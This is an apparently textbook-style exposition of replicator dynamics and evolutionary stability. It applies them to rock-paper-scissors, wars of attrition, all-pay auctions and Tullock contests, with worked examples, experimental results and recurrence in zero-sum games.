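Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, adds u(1 − u)/(u + k) to the payoff of each strategy in the same game, where u is the strategy's share. The term represents the difficulty of finding mates when a type is rare and the harm from crowding when it is common. A larger k makes finding mates harder. With a = b = 1 and k = 1/3, the eigenvalues are still ±0.577i, but the paths spiral slowly outwards instead of forming closed loops.

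Eigenvalues also don't measure how large a disturbance the population can recover from. In Kuperman's model, the real parts are negative for any k below 1/3, so small disturbances die away. But when k is between about 0.134 and 1/3, the boundary also attracts paths, and a population that starts far enough from the centre never returns to it.

### Step 3: Check the sign of d·Ad

If d is a change in the shares, Ad is the resulting change in the payoffs. The number d·Ad is the sum, over all strategies, of the change in share times the change in payoff. It is negative when the payoffs of strategies that gain users fall relative to the payoffs of strategies that lose users. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call this property "self-defeating externalities".

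Moving a share h of the population from Dove to Hawk gives d·Ad = −Ch²/2, so a surplus of Hawks, or of Doves, is self-defeating. In the game of choosing a side of the road, the same move from one side to the other gives +2h², and any surplus feeds itself. For rock-paper-scissors,

d·Ad = (a − b)(d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₁) = −½(a − b)(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²).

The second equality follows from squaring d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. For every disturbance, the sign is negative if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, positive if it adds less, and zero if the two amounts are equal.

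This condition is the ESS test in another form, as Hofbauer and Sandholm show in a few lines. Suppose that x* contains every strategy, and let y be any other mixture. Since all strategies earn the same against x*, so do x* and y:

(x* − y)·Ax* = 0.

The second ESS condition then requires x* to earn more against y than y earns against itself:

(x* − y)·Ay > 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (x* − y)·A(x* − y) < 0. Because x* is in the interior, x* − y can point in the direction of any disturbance d that keeps the shares adding up to one. A mixture of all the strategies is therefore an ESS exactly when d·Ad < 0 for every such nonzero d.

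Trying a few disturbances is not enough to show that the expression is always negative. With three strategies, substituting −d₁ − d₂ for d₃ and collecting terms gives the form −Pd₁² + 2Qd₁d₂ − Rd₂², which is always negative exactly when P is positive and PR is greater than Q². For the lopsided game from step 1, the expression is −2d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + d₂², so P = 2, Q = 1 and R = −1. The mixture fails the test because PR = −2 is less than Q² = 1. Chen and colleagues give the corresponding matrix for any number of strategies.

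When d·Ad is positive for some disturbances and negative for others, the mixture is not an ESS, but it may be stable or unstable. Chen and colleagues discuss one game of each kind, both with an equilibrium of one third each:

| Rows of the payoff table | d·Ad | Eigenvalues | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, −1), (3, 0, −1), (1, 1, 0) | 6d₁d₂ | 0.333 and −1 | unstable saddle |
| (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5), (−1, 3, 0) | 5d₁² − 8d₂² | −0.333 ± 0.471i | asymptotically stable |

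A mixture across two populations cannot pass this step if members of the same population never meet each other. Reversing one population's disturbance then reverses the sign of the sum that corresponds to d·Ad, so the sum cannot be negative for all disturbances. It can be zero for all of them, as in matching pennies.

The eigenvalues in step 2 apply only to the replicator equation, so another learning rule would need its own calculation. The sign of d·Ad, however, depends only on the payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that when d·Ad is never positive, the population approaches the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point under several other rules, including best-response dynamics. Under the logit rule, it approaches a single rest point, which noise can shift away from the Nash equilibrium. But they also construct a rule that always moves towards higher payoffs and fails to converge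 in some of these games. Passing step 3 is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a mixture will remain stable under a different learning rule.

### Step 4: Measure the distance to the equilibrium

The first three steps look only at the equilibrium and its surroundings. To follow a population from far away, one needs a measure of distance whose rate of change is known everywhere. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, has this property:

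H(x) = x₁* ln(x₁*/x₁) + x₂* ln(x₂*/x₂) + …

The relative entropy of x* with respect to x is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as any strategy in the mixture disappears. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (Baez and Pollard, 2015) reviews its use as a measure of how far a population is from equilibrium. Exchanging x and x* generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

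Only the logarithms of the current shares change over time, and the rate of change of ln xᵢ is the strategy's proportional growth rate, (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax. Therefore

H′ = −Σxᵢ*[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] = (x − x*)·Ax.

At an equilibrium with every strategy in use, (x − x*)·Ax* is zero. Subtracting it gives

H′ = (x − x*)·A(x − x*).

This is d·Ad again, with d = x − x*. Step 2 dropped the products of deviations, but this formula is exact for deviations of any size. If d·Ad is negative for every disturbance, H falls everywhere except at the equilibrium. H is then a Lyapunov function, meaning a function that never rises along a path. Since H cannot fall below zero and stops falling only at x*, every path that starts with all the strategies present must end there. An ESS that contains every strategy is thus globally stable. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) proves that an interior state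 is an ESS if and only if relative entropy is a Lyapunov function near it.

For rock-paper-scissors the formula becomes

H′ = −½(a − b)[(x₁ − ⅓)² + (x₂ − ⅓)² + (x₃ − ⅓)²].

Take a population with 50 per cent Rock, 30 per cent Paper and 20 per cent Scissors, for which H = 0.070.

With a = 2 and b = 1, H is falling at a rate of 0.023, and it keeps falling until the shares are equal. The inward spiral that the eigenvalues show near the centre therefore occurs throughout the triangle.

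With a = b = 1, H stays at 0.070 and the population stays on its loop. In a finite population, chance would push it outwards, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes.

With a = 1 and b = 2, H is rising at a rate of 0.023 and grows without limit. The population approaches the boundary, cycling through almost all Rock, almost all Paper and almost all Scissors. Near all Rock, Paper grows at rate a while Scissors shrink at rate b. If Paper takes a time T to take over, Scissors shrink by a factor of about e^(−bT) and then need a time of about bT/a to recover. Each phase therefore lasts about b/a = 2 times as long as the one before. The population never settles, and the equilibrium of one third each does not describe its state at any late time.

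Straight-line distance from the centre can mislead because the spiral is not circular, so this distance rises and falls within each turn. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, a population with 40 per cent Rock, 50 per cent Paper and 10 per cent Scissors is moving away from the centre by this measure, even though H is falling. The average payoff can mislead too. In Hawk-Dove, it can fall as the population approaches a stable equilibrium. It is a reliable guide in games like Rock-Paper-Scissors, where every row of the payoff matrix is a shifted copy of the first. In such games, according to *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (2026), an interior equilibrium at a strict local peak of the average payoff is globally stable.

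The step from local to global stability also depends on players meeting in pairs. With pairs, a strategy's payoff is a linear function of the shares, and the formula for H′ holds everywhere. When four players meet at once, payoffs can depend on the cube of a share. Suppose there are two strategies, the first has share x, and its payoff advantage over the second is −(x − 0.2)(x − 0.5)(x − 0.8). Populations that start below 0.5 then settle at 0.2, and those that start above 0.5 settle at 0.8. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives a four-player game with two interior ESSs, neither of which can be globally stable.

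### Stable mixtures that are not evolutionarily stable

Every mixture that passes step 3 also passes step 2, but the mixture in the lopsided game passes step 2 and fails step 3. Its eigenvalues are −0.203 ± 2.07i, so each turn around the equilibrium cuts a small deviation nearly in half. The equilibrium is also globally stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that in any rock-paper-scissors game, with payoffs for draws set to zero, the mixture is globally stable if the product of the three winning payoffs is greater than the product of the three losses. Here the products are 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 and 3 × 4 × 2 = 24.

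But d·Ad is positive for some disturbances. Moving 30 per cent of the population from the third strategy to the second gives +0.09, so relative entropy rises at first. The path then turns, and over a full revolution relative entropy falls more than it rises. It is still a valid measure of distance here, but it is not a Lyapunov function, so step 4 cannot prove stability.

The ESS condition is stricter because it must also hold when individual players randomise. Suppose everyone in the lopsided game plays the equilibrium mixture, except for a few mutants who play the second strategy 30 percentage points more often and the third 30 points less. If s is the mutants' share, they earn 0.09s more than the others, so they spread until they take over. With only two types of player, average play can move only along a straight line, so it cannot turn back as it does when each player uses a single pure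 strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem by Ross Cressman that a strategy is an ESS if and only if average play returns to it for every set of types, mixed or pure, that can together produce it.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a family of games with the rows (0, 2 − α, 4), (6, 0, −4) and (−2, 8 − α, 0), which includes the lopsided game at α = 5. The mixture is an ESS for α between −16 and 3.5, stable but not an ESS between 3.5 and 6.5, and unstable between 6.5 and 14. At α = 6.5, the paths are closed loops. A modeller who tested stability with the ESS condition alone would wrongly reject the mixtures for α between 3.5 and 6.5.

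A stable mixture that is not an ESS may also be stable only against small disturbances. In the second game in the table under step 3, the population returns to one third each after a small disturbance. But if it starts with 90 per cent using the first strategy and 5 per cent using each of the others, the strategies earn 0.10, −2.45 and −0.75, and the first takes over. The first strategy alone is an ESS. *Evolutionary games on graphs* cites a theorem by Bishop and Cannings that if an ESS uses only strategies that another mixture also uses, the other mixture cannot be an ESS. *Le Chatelier principle in replicator dynamics* (2011) notes that with three strategies, a stable interior mixture can exist alongside at most one such ESS, in which everyone uses the same strategy.

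In two-strategy games, every asymptotically stable state is an ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the same is true for any number of strategies when both players always receive equal payoffs. Contests do not meet this condition, because only one player wins the prize.

With four or more strategies, a population that leaves an unstable mixture may settle on a limit cycle instead of approaching the boundary. Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, extend the ESS condition to such cycles by comparing payoffs averaged over a full period. They prove that every cycle that meets this condition attracts nearby paths. The converse fails here too, as they show with an attracting cycle that does not meet the condition.

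## Wars of attrition, all-pay auctions and Tullock contests

In Hawk-Dove, a player either fights or gives way. In most contests, players also choose how much effort to spend, and theorists usually describe that choice with one of three models. In a *war of attrition*, two rivals wait, losing payoff as they do, until one gives up. In an *all-pay auction*, every contestant pays their bid and the highest bidder wins. In a *Tullock contest*, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, extra effort raises the chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

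The two-player war of attrition and all-pay auction have similar mixed equilibria. In both, players earn nothing on average, and their average combined spending equals the value of the prize. But under the replicator equation, a disturbed population returns to the equilibrium of the war of attrition and not to that of the all-pay auction.

### Equilibrium in the war of attrition

Two players want a prize worth V. Each decides in advance how long to hold out, and waiting costs one unit of payoff per unit of time. The fight ends when the less patient player gives up, so both pay for the same length of time. A player who plans to wait for a time t and meets a rival who plans to wait for a time s therefore earns

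- V − s if t is longer than s;
- −t if t is shorter than s;
- V/2 − t if they are equal.

If everyone quit at the same time, a player could win the whole prize by holding out a moment longer. The equilibrium therefore has to be mixed, and at every moment a player must be indifferent between quitting and waiting a little longer. Waiting for a further short time dt costs dt. If the rival gives up at a rate h, it wins V with probability h dt. The two balance when hV = 1, so players give up at the constant rate 1/V, however long the fight has lasted. A constant quitting rate produces an exponential distribution of waiting times, with density

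(1/V)exp(−t/V).

When the prize is worth V = 10, players plan to wait for 10 on average, but the average fight lasts only 5 because it ends when the first player gives up. Each player loses 5 on average by waiting and wins 10 half the time. About 37 per cent of players plan to wait for longer than the prize is worth. Time already spent is lost whether or not a player continues, so it has no bearing on that decision.

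### Equilibrium in the all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, each player pays their own bid, whether they win or lose. If F(b) is the share of players who bid less than b, a bid of b for a prize worth V earns VF(b) − b on average. At equilibrium, all bids in use must earn the same. The lowest bid must be zero, because a player who almost always loses does better to pay nothing. A bid of zero earns nothing, so VF(b) − b = 0 for every bid in use, and F(b) = b/V. Bids are therefore spread evenly between 0 and V. A bid above V loses money even when it wins.

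With V = 10, the average bid is 5, and again each player pays 5 on average and wins 10 half the time.

### Why only one of the mixtures is stable

A disturbance d changes the share of players who choose each strategy b by d(b), and these changes add up to zero. A mixture of all the strategies is stable under the replicator equation if d·Ad, the sum over strategies of the change in share times the change in payoff, is negative for every disturbance d.

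When b meets b′, the two players' winnings always add up to V. The prize terms therefore add up to (V/2)(Σd(b))² = 0, so the sum depends only on the costs.

In the all-pay auction, a player who chooses b pays b against every opponent. The cost terms are

−Σ Σ d(b)d(b′)b = −(Σ b d(b)) × (Σ d(b′)) = 0.

In the war of attrition, the cost is min(b, b′), the time during which both players are still waiting. Let D(t) be the change in the share of players who plan to wait longer than t. Then

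−Σ Σ d(b)d(b′)min(b, b′) = −∫D(t)² dt,

which is negative for every disturbance.

Suppose that 10 per cent of players switch from a waiting time of 4 to 6. D(t) is then 0.1 between times 4 and 6 and zero elsewhere, so d·Ad = −0.02. The players who switch prolong the fights of others who wait past time 4, which makes patience less profitable. In an all-pay auction, a switch from bids of 4 to 6 gives d·Ad = 0. The switch makes bids between 4 and 6 less likely to win, but each player still pays their own bid.

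A small all-pay auction makes the neutral case easy to recognise. Let the prize be worth 3 and allow only bids of 0, 1 and 2, with ties splitting the prize. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | against 0 | against 1 | against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bid 0** | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bid 1** | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Bid 2** | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The replicator equation depends only on differences between the strategies' payoffs, so we can subtract a constant from any column. Subtracting 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 leaves the rows (0, −0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0). This is rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses: 1 beats 0, 2 beats 1, and 0 beats 2 because a bid of 2 wins the prize but pays more than it needed to. The shares follow closed loops around one third each, and a small loop takes about 22 units of time.

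In a war of attrition over the same prize, suppose players can quit at 0, 3 or 6, and two players who both last until 6 split the prize. At equilibrium, 60 per cent of players quit at 0, 20 per cent at 3 and 20 per cent at 6. The eigenvalues are −0.3 and −0.9, so small disturbances die away without cycling.

The two-player all-pay auction becomes a zero-sum contest if we add the opponent's bid to each player's payoff and subtract V/2. These adjustments do not depend on the player's own bid, so they change neither the best replies nor the replicator equation.

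### When effort can take any value

The usual replicator model has a separate equation for each strategy, but waiting times and bids can take any value in a range. In *Evolutionary Dynamics on Infinite Strategy Spaces*, Oechssler and Riedel (1998) extended the replicator equation to these cases by tracking the share of players whose strategies fall in each set of strategies. They prove that if payoffs are bounded, the extended equation has exactly one solution from each starting population.

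The war of attrition fails this condition as it stands, because a player can lose any amount. Oechssler and Riedel therefore cap the waiting time at M and split the prize between two players who both reach the cap. In equilibrium, quitting times follow the exponential distribution up to M − V/2. Players who are still in at that point all wait until M, since they can then get a share of the prize. With V = 10 and M = 30, about 8 per cent of players wait until M.

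The quadratic form still determines the outcome. Relative entropy, the measure of distance from equilibrium used earlier, falls at a rate of at least ∫D(t)² dt, where D is now calculated between the current population and the equilibrium. Oechssler and Riedel use this bound to prove that the population approaches the equilibrium from any initial population with finite relative entropy.

That condition on the initial population matters more here than in games with only a few strategies. The population must start with players across the whole range of waiting times that the equilibrium uses. If every player's initial waiting time is a whole number of minutes, nobody will ever wait for 90 seconds, because the replicator equation creates no new strategies.

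The distance between two populations can also be measured in more than one way. If everyone in one population waits 60 seconds and everyone in another waits 61, their behaviour is nearly the same, but every member of the first would have to change strategy to turn it into the second. Oechssler and Riedel set up the equation using a strict measure based on the share of players who would have to switch, which puts these two populations as far apart as any two can be. They prove convergence in the war of attrition under a looser measure, meaning that for almost every time t, the share of players who quit by t approaches its equilibrium value.

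With infinitely many strategies, even a *strict* equilibrium, in which any deviation lowers a player's payoff, can be unstable. Oechssler and Riedel construct a game in which everyone choosing 1 is such an equilibrium. Against an opponent who chooses 1, a player who chooses x earns 1 − |x − 1|. Against any other opponent, choosing 1 earns nothing and any other choice earns 1. If 2 per cent of players move to 1.01, they earn 0.01 less than the rest against players who chose 1, but a full point more against each other. They average 0.990, while those who stay at 1 average 0.980, so the deviation spreads. With finitely many strategies, every deviation from a strict equilibrium lowers a player's payoff by at least some fixed amount, and a small enough group of deviants cannot make up for that loss when they meet each other. On a continuum, a smaller group can choose a smaller deviation.

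A grid can therefore create stability that the continuous contest lacks. Burkhard Hehenkamp had studied two firms that compete on price, where the cheaper one serves the whole market. He found that the lowest price above cost is stable if prices move in fixed steps. With continuous prices there is no lowest price above cost, and the only equilibrium, a price equal to cost, is unstable.

### All-pay auctions in the laboratory

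Stephenson tested an all-pay auction in which three bidders compete for two equal prizes, a change that makes the mixture unstable instead of neutral. A bidder loses only if both rivals bid more, which happens with probability (1 − F(b))². Equating all payoffs to zero gives

F(b) = 1 − √(1 − b/V),

so players mostly bid near V, and the average bid is two-thirds of V.

Suppose a disturbance changes the share of players who bid more than b by g(b). The payoff to b then changes by −2V(1 − F(b))g(b). Multiplying this by the change in the share of players bidding b and summing over all bids gives +V∫f(b)g(b)² db, where f is the equilibrium density. This sum is always positive, so every disturbance reinforces itself. A surplus of high bids hurts low bidders most, because they are already likely to have one rival above them. With three bidders and only one prize, the sum is negative and the mixture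 is stable.

Stephenson makes the same point with a group of invaders who always bid V. If they are 1 per cent of the population and each prize is worth $7, players who use the equilibrium mixture lose about 2.4 cents per auction on average, while the invaders lose almost nothing.

His subjects were students at Texas A&M University. They received $10 and competed for prizes of $7 in one continuous 40-minute period. They could change their bids at any time with a mouse click, and each earned the average payoff from matches with every possible pair of other players. In one session, 27 players saw only their own bid and payoff. In another, 30 players also saw everyone else's.

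| | Equilibrium | Saw own results only | Saw everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | $4.67 | $3.57 | $4.47 |
| Bids above $7 | 0% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Average payoff, including the $10 | $10.00 | $11.11 | $10.21 |
| Length of a bidding cycle | no cycle | 20–40 seconds | about 5 seconds |

Bids cycled in both sessions. Players outbid one another by small amounts until little profit was left, then some dropped their bids to near zero and bidding rose again. Play in the last ten minutes was no closer to equilibrium than in the first ten. Extra information brought the average bid nearer to its equilibrium value but made the cycles faster, so an average close to equilibrium is not evidence that players have settled there. Each condition had only one session, so the effect of information is less certain than the existence of the cycles.

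Stephenson compared the logit rule, a model of noisy optimisation, with a model of imitation in which players choose bids close to that of the highest earner. The logit rule fitted better in both sessions. Its advantage was by far the largest where players could see everyone's results, even though they could copy the leader there with just a click on the highest bar on the screen. Players who saw only their own results mostly stayed close to their previous bid, as expected from trial and error. This is evidence against copying the leader, but it does not directly test the replicator equation, in which players may imitate anyone who earns more than they do.

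Stephenson and Brown (2020), in *Playing the field in all-pay auctions*, added auctions with two bidders and one prize. They write that evolutionary models predict convergence in these auctions. This is true of best-response and logit dynamics, but under the replicator equation the mixture is only neutrally stable. In the summary of a working paper with Brown, Stephenson similarly writes that models of optimisation predict convergence in the auctions they tested, while models of imitation do not.

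In the experiment, bids cycled in both kinds of auction, but behaviour was less stable with two prizes. This difference fits the sign of the quadratic form. Bids may have cycled with one prize because the pull towards equilibrium was weak or absent, or because the group was too small for individual players' repeated errors to average out. Stephenson and Brown also found that players bid less than in equilibrium, whereas earlier experiments with separate rounds had generally found overbidding.

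### Tullock contests

In an all-pay auction, a bid that is higher by one cent wins for certain. A Tullock contest makes the result less sensitive to effort. If n players spend x₁, …, xₙ, player i wins the prize with probability

xᵢʳ/(x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ),

or receives that share of it. The exponent r measures how strongly effort affects the result. A player who spends twice as much as a single rival wins with probability 2/3 if r = 1, 4/5 if r = 2 and 32/33 if r = 5. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction. Bitcoin mining is close to the case r = 1, since a miner's chance of earning the next reward is proportional to the computing effort spent.

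If everyone else spends x, a player who also spends x gains r(n − 1)V/(n²x) from each further unit of effort. Setting this equal to the cost of 1 gives the symmetric Nash effort,

x = r(n − 1)V/n².

With two players, each spends rV/4 in the symmetric equilibrium. Each wins V/2 on average and keeps V(2 − r)/4, which is positive only if r is below 2. At r = 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize. If r is above 2, each would do better to spend nothing, but the other could then win with only a tiny effort, so no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. With n players, the limit on r is n/(n − 1). Sano (2006), in *Imitative learning in Tullock contests*, notes that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists beyond this limit, and that players together spend at most V on average.

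The calculation for the all-pay auction carries over to any two-player Tullock contest. The chances of winning add up to one and each player pays only for their own effort, so d·Ad is zero for every r. If r is below 2, let q be the share of players who use the Nash effort. Under the replicator equation, q grows at a rate equal to the average amount that the population's members would lose by playing their current strategies, instead of the Nash effort, against a Nash player. With V = 4 and r = 1, for example, the Nash effort is 1, and a player who spends 2 against it earns 1/3 less than one who spends 1. If 90 per cent of the population spends 2 and the rest spends 1, q grows at a rate of 0.3. The loss is positive for every other effort, so with a finite list of efforts that includes the Nash effort, q rises until everyone uses it. When r is above 2, the strategies in a mixed equilibrium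 lose nothing against it, so although the population may drop efforts that the equilibrium does not use, nothing draws it towards the equilibrium proportions.

### Players who adjust their own effort

A firm in a long contest may change its own spending gradually instead of copying another firm. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) studies players who take turns switching to their best reply. Costs are *convex* if each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. The convex case includes contests with r up to 1, because one can rewrite an exponent below 1 as a more steeply rising cost.

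Ghosh proves that identical players approach the only equilibrium as long as each keeps getting a turn. Two players approach it very fast. With V = 1 and r = 1, the best reply to an effort s is √s − s. If one player starts at 0.04, successive replies are 0.16, 0.24, 0.2499 and 0.2500. The best reply hardly changes when s is close to the equilibrium effort of 1/4, so each error is much smaller than the last.

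Players with different costs may never settle into equilibrium. Suppose effort costs one player k times as much per unit as the other. Near the equilibrium, each round of best replies multiplies a small deviation by −(k − 1)²/(4k). The deviation therefore grows once k exceeds about 5.83. It shrinks to an eighth of its size when k = 2 and roughly doubles when k = 10. Ghosh gives an example in which best replies end in a cycle even though costs rise more and more steeply with effort.

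The cycles come from the size of the steps. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024), players move smoothly towards their best replies instead of jumping to them. In the example with unequal costs, the eigenvalues become −1 ± i(k − 1)/(2√k). Their real part is −1 for every k, so deviations die away. Elkind and colleagues prove convergence for any number of players and any convex costs. They measure distance from equilibrium by total regret, the sum of what the players could gain by switching to their best replies. They extend the result to players who take small separate steps and to players who respond to the average of their rivals' past efforts. A firm that can change its budget only slowly is closer to these cases than to Ghosh's.

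### Spite and overspending in small populations

In the equilibria so far, players have not spent more on average than the prize is worth, but that can change when the contestants are the whole population. A player in a large population can gain share only by earning more. In a contest among five players who compare themselves with each other, a player can also get ahead by making the others earn less, which biologists call spite.

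Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests*, applied a version of the ESS for finite populations. An effort x passes the test if a single mutant who spends y never earns more than the other players in the same contest. The mutant's lead is

V(yʳ − xʳ)/(yʳ + (n − 1)xʳ) − y + x.

It must be greatest at y = x, where it is zero. Setting its slope to zero there gives

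x = rV/n,

which is n/(n − 1) times the Nash effort. The gap is large for two players, who spend twice as much as in the Nash equilibrium, and vanishes as the population grows.

In a Tullock contest with five players, a prize of 100 and r = 1, the Nash effort is 16 and each player earns 4. If one player raises their effort to 20, their payoff falls to 3.81, but they still earn more than their rivals, whose payoffs fall to 3.05 each. If all five raise their effort to 20, they earn nothing. A player who then cuts back to 16 earns 0.67, but the others earn 0.83 each, so the lower effort does not spread.

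Total spending is rV, so with r above 1 the players together spend more than the prize is worth. With r = 1.2 in the same example, each player spends 24 to win 20 on average and loses 4. A player who stops spending loses nothing, but the other four then win 25 each on average and earn 1, so the player who dropped out still earns less than they do.

Whether people would keep this up depends on how they imitate. Sano modelled players who copy whichever strategy earned the most in the last round and occasionally try another at random. If they experiment very rarely, each player spends rV/n almost all the time, for every r up to n, because they copy the best earner even if that player lost money. Sano considers this implausible, since players can see that they would avoid a loss by spending nothing. If players never copy a strategy that made a loss, total spending with r above 1 nearly always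 settles at about the value of the prize. Imitation can therefore explain why players together spend about as much as the prize is worth, but lasting losses require players who care only about their rank.

Contestants often do not know how many rivals they face. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, let each of n potential players take part with probability p. The stable effort is again n/(n − 1) times the Nash effort, whatever the value of p. Expected spending exceeds the prize only if r is above 1 and participation is likely enough. If players choose whether to enter and must pay a fee, their total spending may exceed the prize even when r is below 1, because they enter too often and try too hard.

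Gu and colleagues also point out that the stable effort equals the Nash effort in a different contest, where the losers pay for the prize. Some political contests work this way, for example when taxes on other groups fund a benefit for one group. In these contests, spending that looks spiteful may be self-interested.

Participants in contest experiments often put in more effort than in the Nash equilibrium, but this does not show that spite is the cause. An experiment by Roman Sheremeta, which Gu and colleagues cite, compared several explanations and found that impulsiveness was the most important.

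### Beliefs that spread in place of efforts

*The evolution of mixed conjectures in the rent-extraction game* (Brito, Datta and Dixon, 2012) applies the replicator equation to beliefs about how a rival will react, rather than to amounts of effort. Two firms compete in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize worth 1. A firm with belief φ expects that if it changes its effort by one unit, its rival will change effort by φ units. A firm with φ = 1 expects its rival to match any increase, so it has little reason to spend more. A firm with φ = 0 takes its rival's effort as given, as in a Nash equilibrium.

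Brito and colleagues write ϕ = 1 + φ, so that beliefs run from 0 to 2, and show that a firm with belief ϕ earns

ϕψ²/(ϕ + ψ)²

against a rival with belief ψ. For three of these beliefs, the payoffs are:

| | against 1 | against 1.5 | against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief 1** | 0.250 | 0.360 | 0.444 |
| **Belief 1.5** | 0.240 | 0.375 | 0.490 |
| **Belief 2** | 0.222 | 0.367 | 0.500 |

In each column, a firm earns the most by sharing its rival's belief, so the game is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than like Hawk-Dove. A population is stable when everyone holds the same one of these beliefs, but a population that shares belief 1 earns half as much as one that shares belief 2.

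There are also two mixed equilibria. In one, 60 per cent of firms hold belief 1 and 40 per cent belief 1.5. In the other, 57 per cent hold belief 1.5 and 43 per cent belief 2. Neither is an ESS. If the share with belief 1 in the first mixture rises slightly above 60 per cent, belief 1 takes over; if it falls slightly below, belief 1.5 does. Both mixtures lie on boundaries between *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting points that lead to the same final state. A population reaches such a mixture only if it starts exactly on a boundary, and the smallest disturbance then pushes it into one basin or the other.

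Beliefs give a different result from efforts because a firm's belief affects what both firms spend. A firm's choice of effort changes only its own costs, which is why d·Ad was zero. If a firm adopts a more cooperative belief, its rival's effort changes too, and the firm gains most when the rival is equally cooperative, so d·Ad is positive for a shift from belief 1 to belief 1.5.

The most profitable belief does not necessarily have the largest basin of attraction. If two-thirds of firms hold belief 1 and one-third hold belief 2, both groups earn 0.315, while a rare firm with belief 1.5 earns 0.323. The intermediate belief does fairly well against both extremes, which do badly against each other, so it can spread from a tiny share of the population to all of it.

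## When the cycles never die out

In the all-pay auction with bids of 0, 1 and 2, the population circles its mixed equilibrium forever. In rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses, the population's cycles move ever closer to the boundary. The two populations fail to settle for different reasons, which determine whether the equilibrium still has any predictive value and whether the cycle would persist if payoffs changed slightly.

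Three mechanisms keep a population cycling. In a zero-sum contest, the dynamics conserve a quantity that keeps each population on the orbit where it started. A limit cycle draws populations from different starting points onto the same loop. In a heteroclinic cycle, the population approaches one pure strategy after another and stays near each one longer than the last.

### What a zero-sum contest conserves

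When two members of one population play a zero-sum contest, the payoff to strategy i against j is minus the payoff to j against i. The two terms that each pair of strategies contributes to d·Ad therefore cancel, so d·Ad is zero for every disturbance d. If an equilibrium uses every strategy, the relative entropy H between it and the population changes at the rate d·Ad, so H is constant along every path. The same holds for two-player all-pay auctions and Tullock contests with such an equilibrium, because d·Ad is zero there too.

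A constant H also stops any strategy from dying out, because H grows without limit as a share approaches zero. In rock-paper-scissors with wins and losses of equal size and starting shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the product of the three shares stays at 0.03, so each share moves between 17.7 and 51.9 per cent.

### Why the population comes back

With three strategies, the states with a given H form a closed curve, and the population can only go round it. With more strategies, these states form a surface or a higher-dimensional set, on which a path might never return close to where it started. Ruling this out requires a second conserved quantity, volume.

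The volume in question is measured in the logarithms of the ratios between shares, ln(xᵢ/x₁). In these coordinates, a small patch of starting points grows at the rate

Σ xᵢAᵢᵢ − x·Ax,

which is what players would earn on average against their own strategy, minus what they earn on average in the population. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, the rate is −2x(1 − x), so patches shrink, as they must around a stable mixture. In a zero-sum contest both terms are zero and every patch keeps its volume.

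The French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that paths which stay in a bounded region and preserve volume must return. The argument has four steps:

1. Because H is constant, a population that starts with H below some value stays in the region where H is below that value. In the logarithmic coordinates, this region has a finite volume.
2. Follow a small patch of starting points for one unit of time, then two, then three. Each image has the same volume as the patch.
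3. A finite region has no room for infinitely many separate images of equal volume. Two must overlap, for example those after 5 and 12 units.
4. Run both back by 5 units. The image after 7 units overlaps the original patch, so some populations have returned to where they began.

The populations that never return to the patch have images that never overlap, so together they must have zero volume. Almost every population in the patch therefore returns to it, and repeating the argument shows that it does so infinitely often. Because the patch can be arbitrarily small, these returns can be arbitrarily close to the starting point, a property called recurrence.

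In *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, Boone and Piliouras (2019) prove that a zero-sum contest within one population is recurrent if and only if it has an equilibrium that uses every strategy. With three strategies, every path is exactly periodic. They also prove that only zero-sum contests, up to constants added to columns, preserve this volume. The recurrence result extends to networks of populations with zero-sum contests both within and between populations.

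Recurrence is weaker than periodicity. In a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, each move beats two others and loses to the other two. Near the equilibrium, where each move has a share of one fifth, the linear equations combine two oscillations with periods of 10.2 and 43.2 units of time. The ratio of the periods is 2 + √5, which is irrational, so the combined motion comes arbitrarily close to repeating but never repeats exactly.

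### Zero-sum contests that lose strategies

If no equilibrium uses every strategy, H falls instead of staying constant. Ethan Akin and Viktor Losert proved in 1984 that the strategies that no equilibrium uses then vanish. Boone and Piliouras illustrate this by adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, "Fork", which loses 10 to each of the others. Fork's share drops from 25 per cent to 1 per cent in 0.35 units of time, while a small loop among the other three moves takes 10.9. If those three start with equal shares, the population converges to one third each. If they start at 3/16, 5/16 and 1/4, it approaches a closed loop among the three. Similarly, if players in the all-pay auction for a prize of 3 may also bid 3, that bid disappears and the other bids go on cycling.

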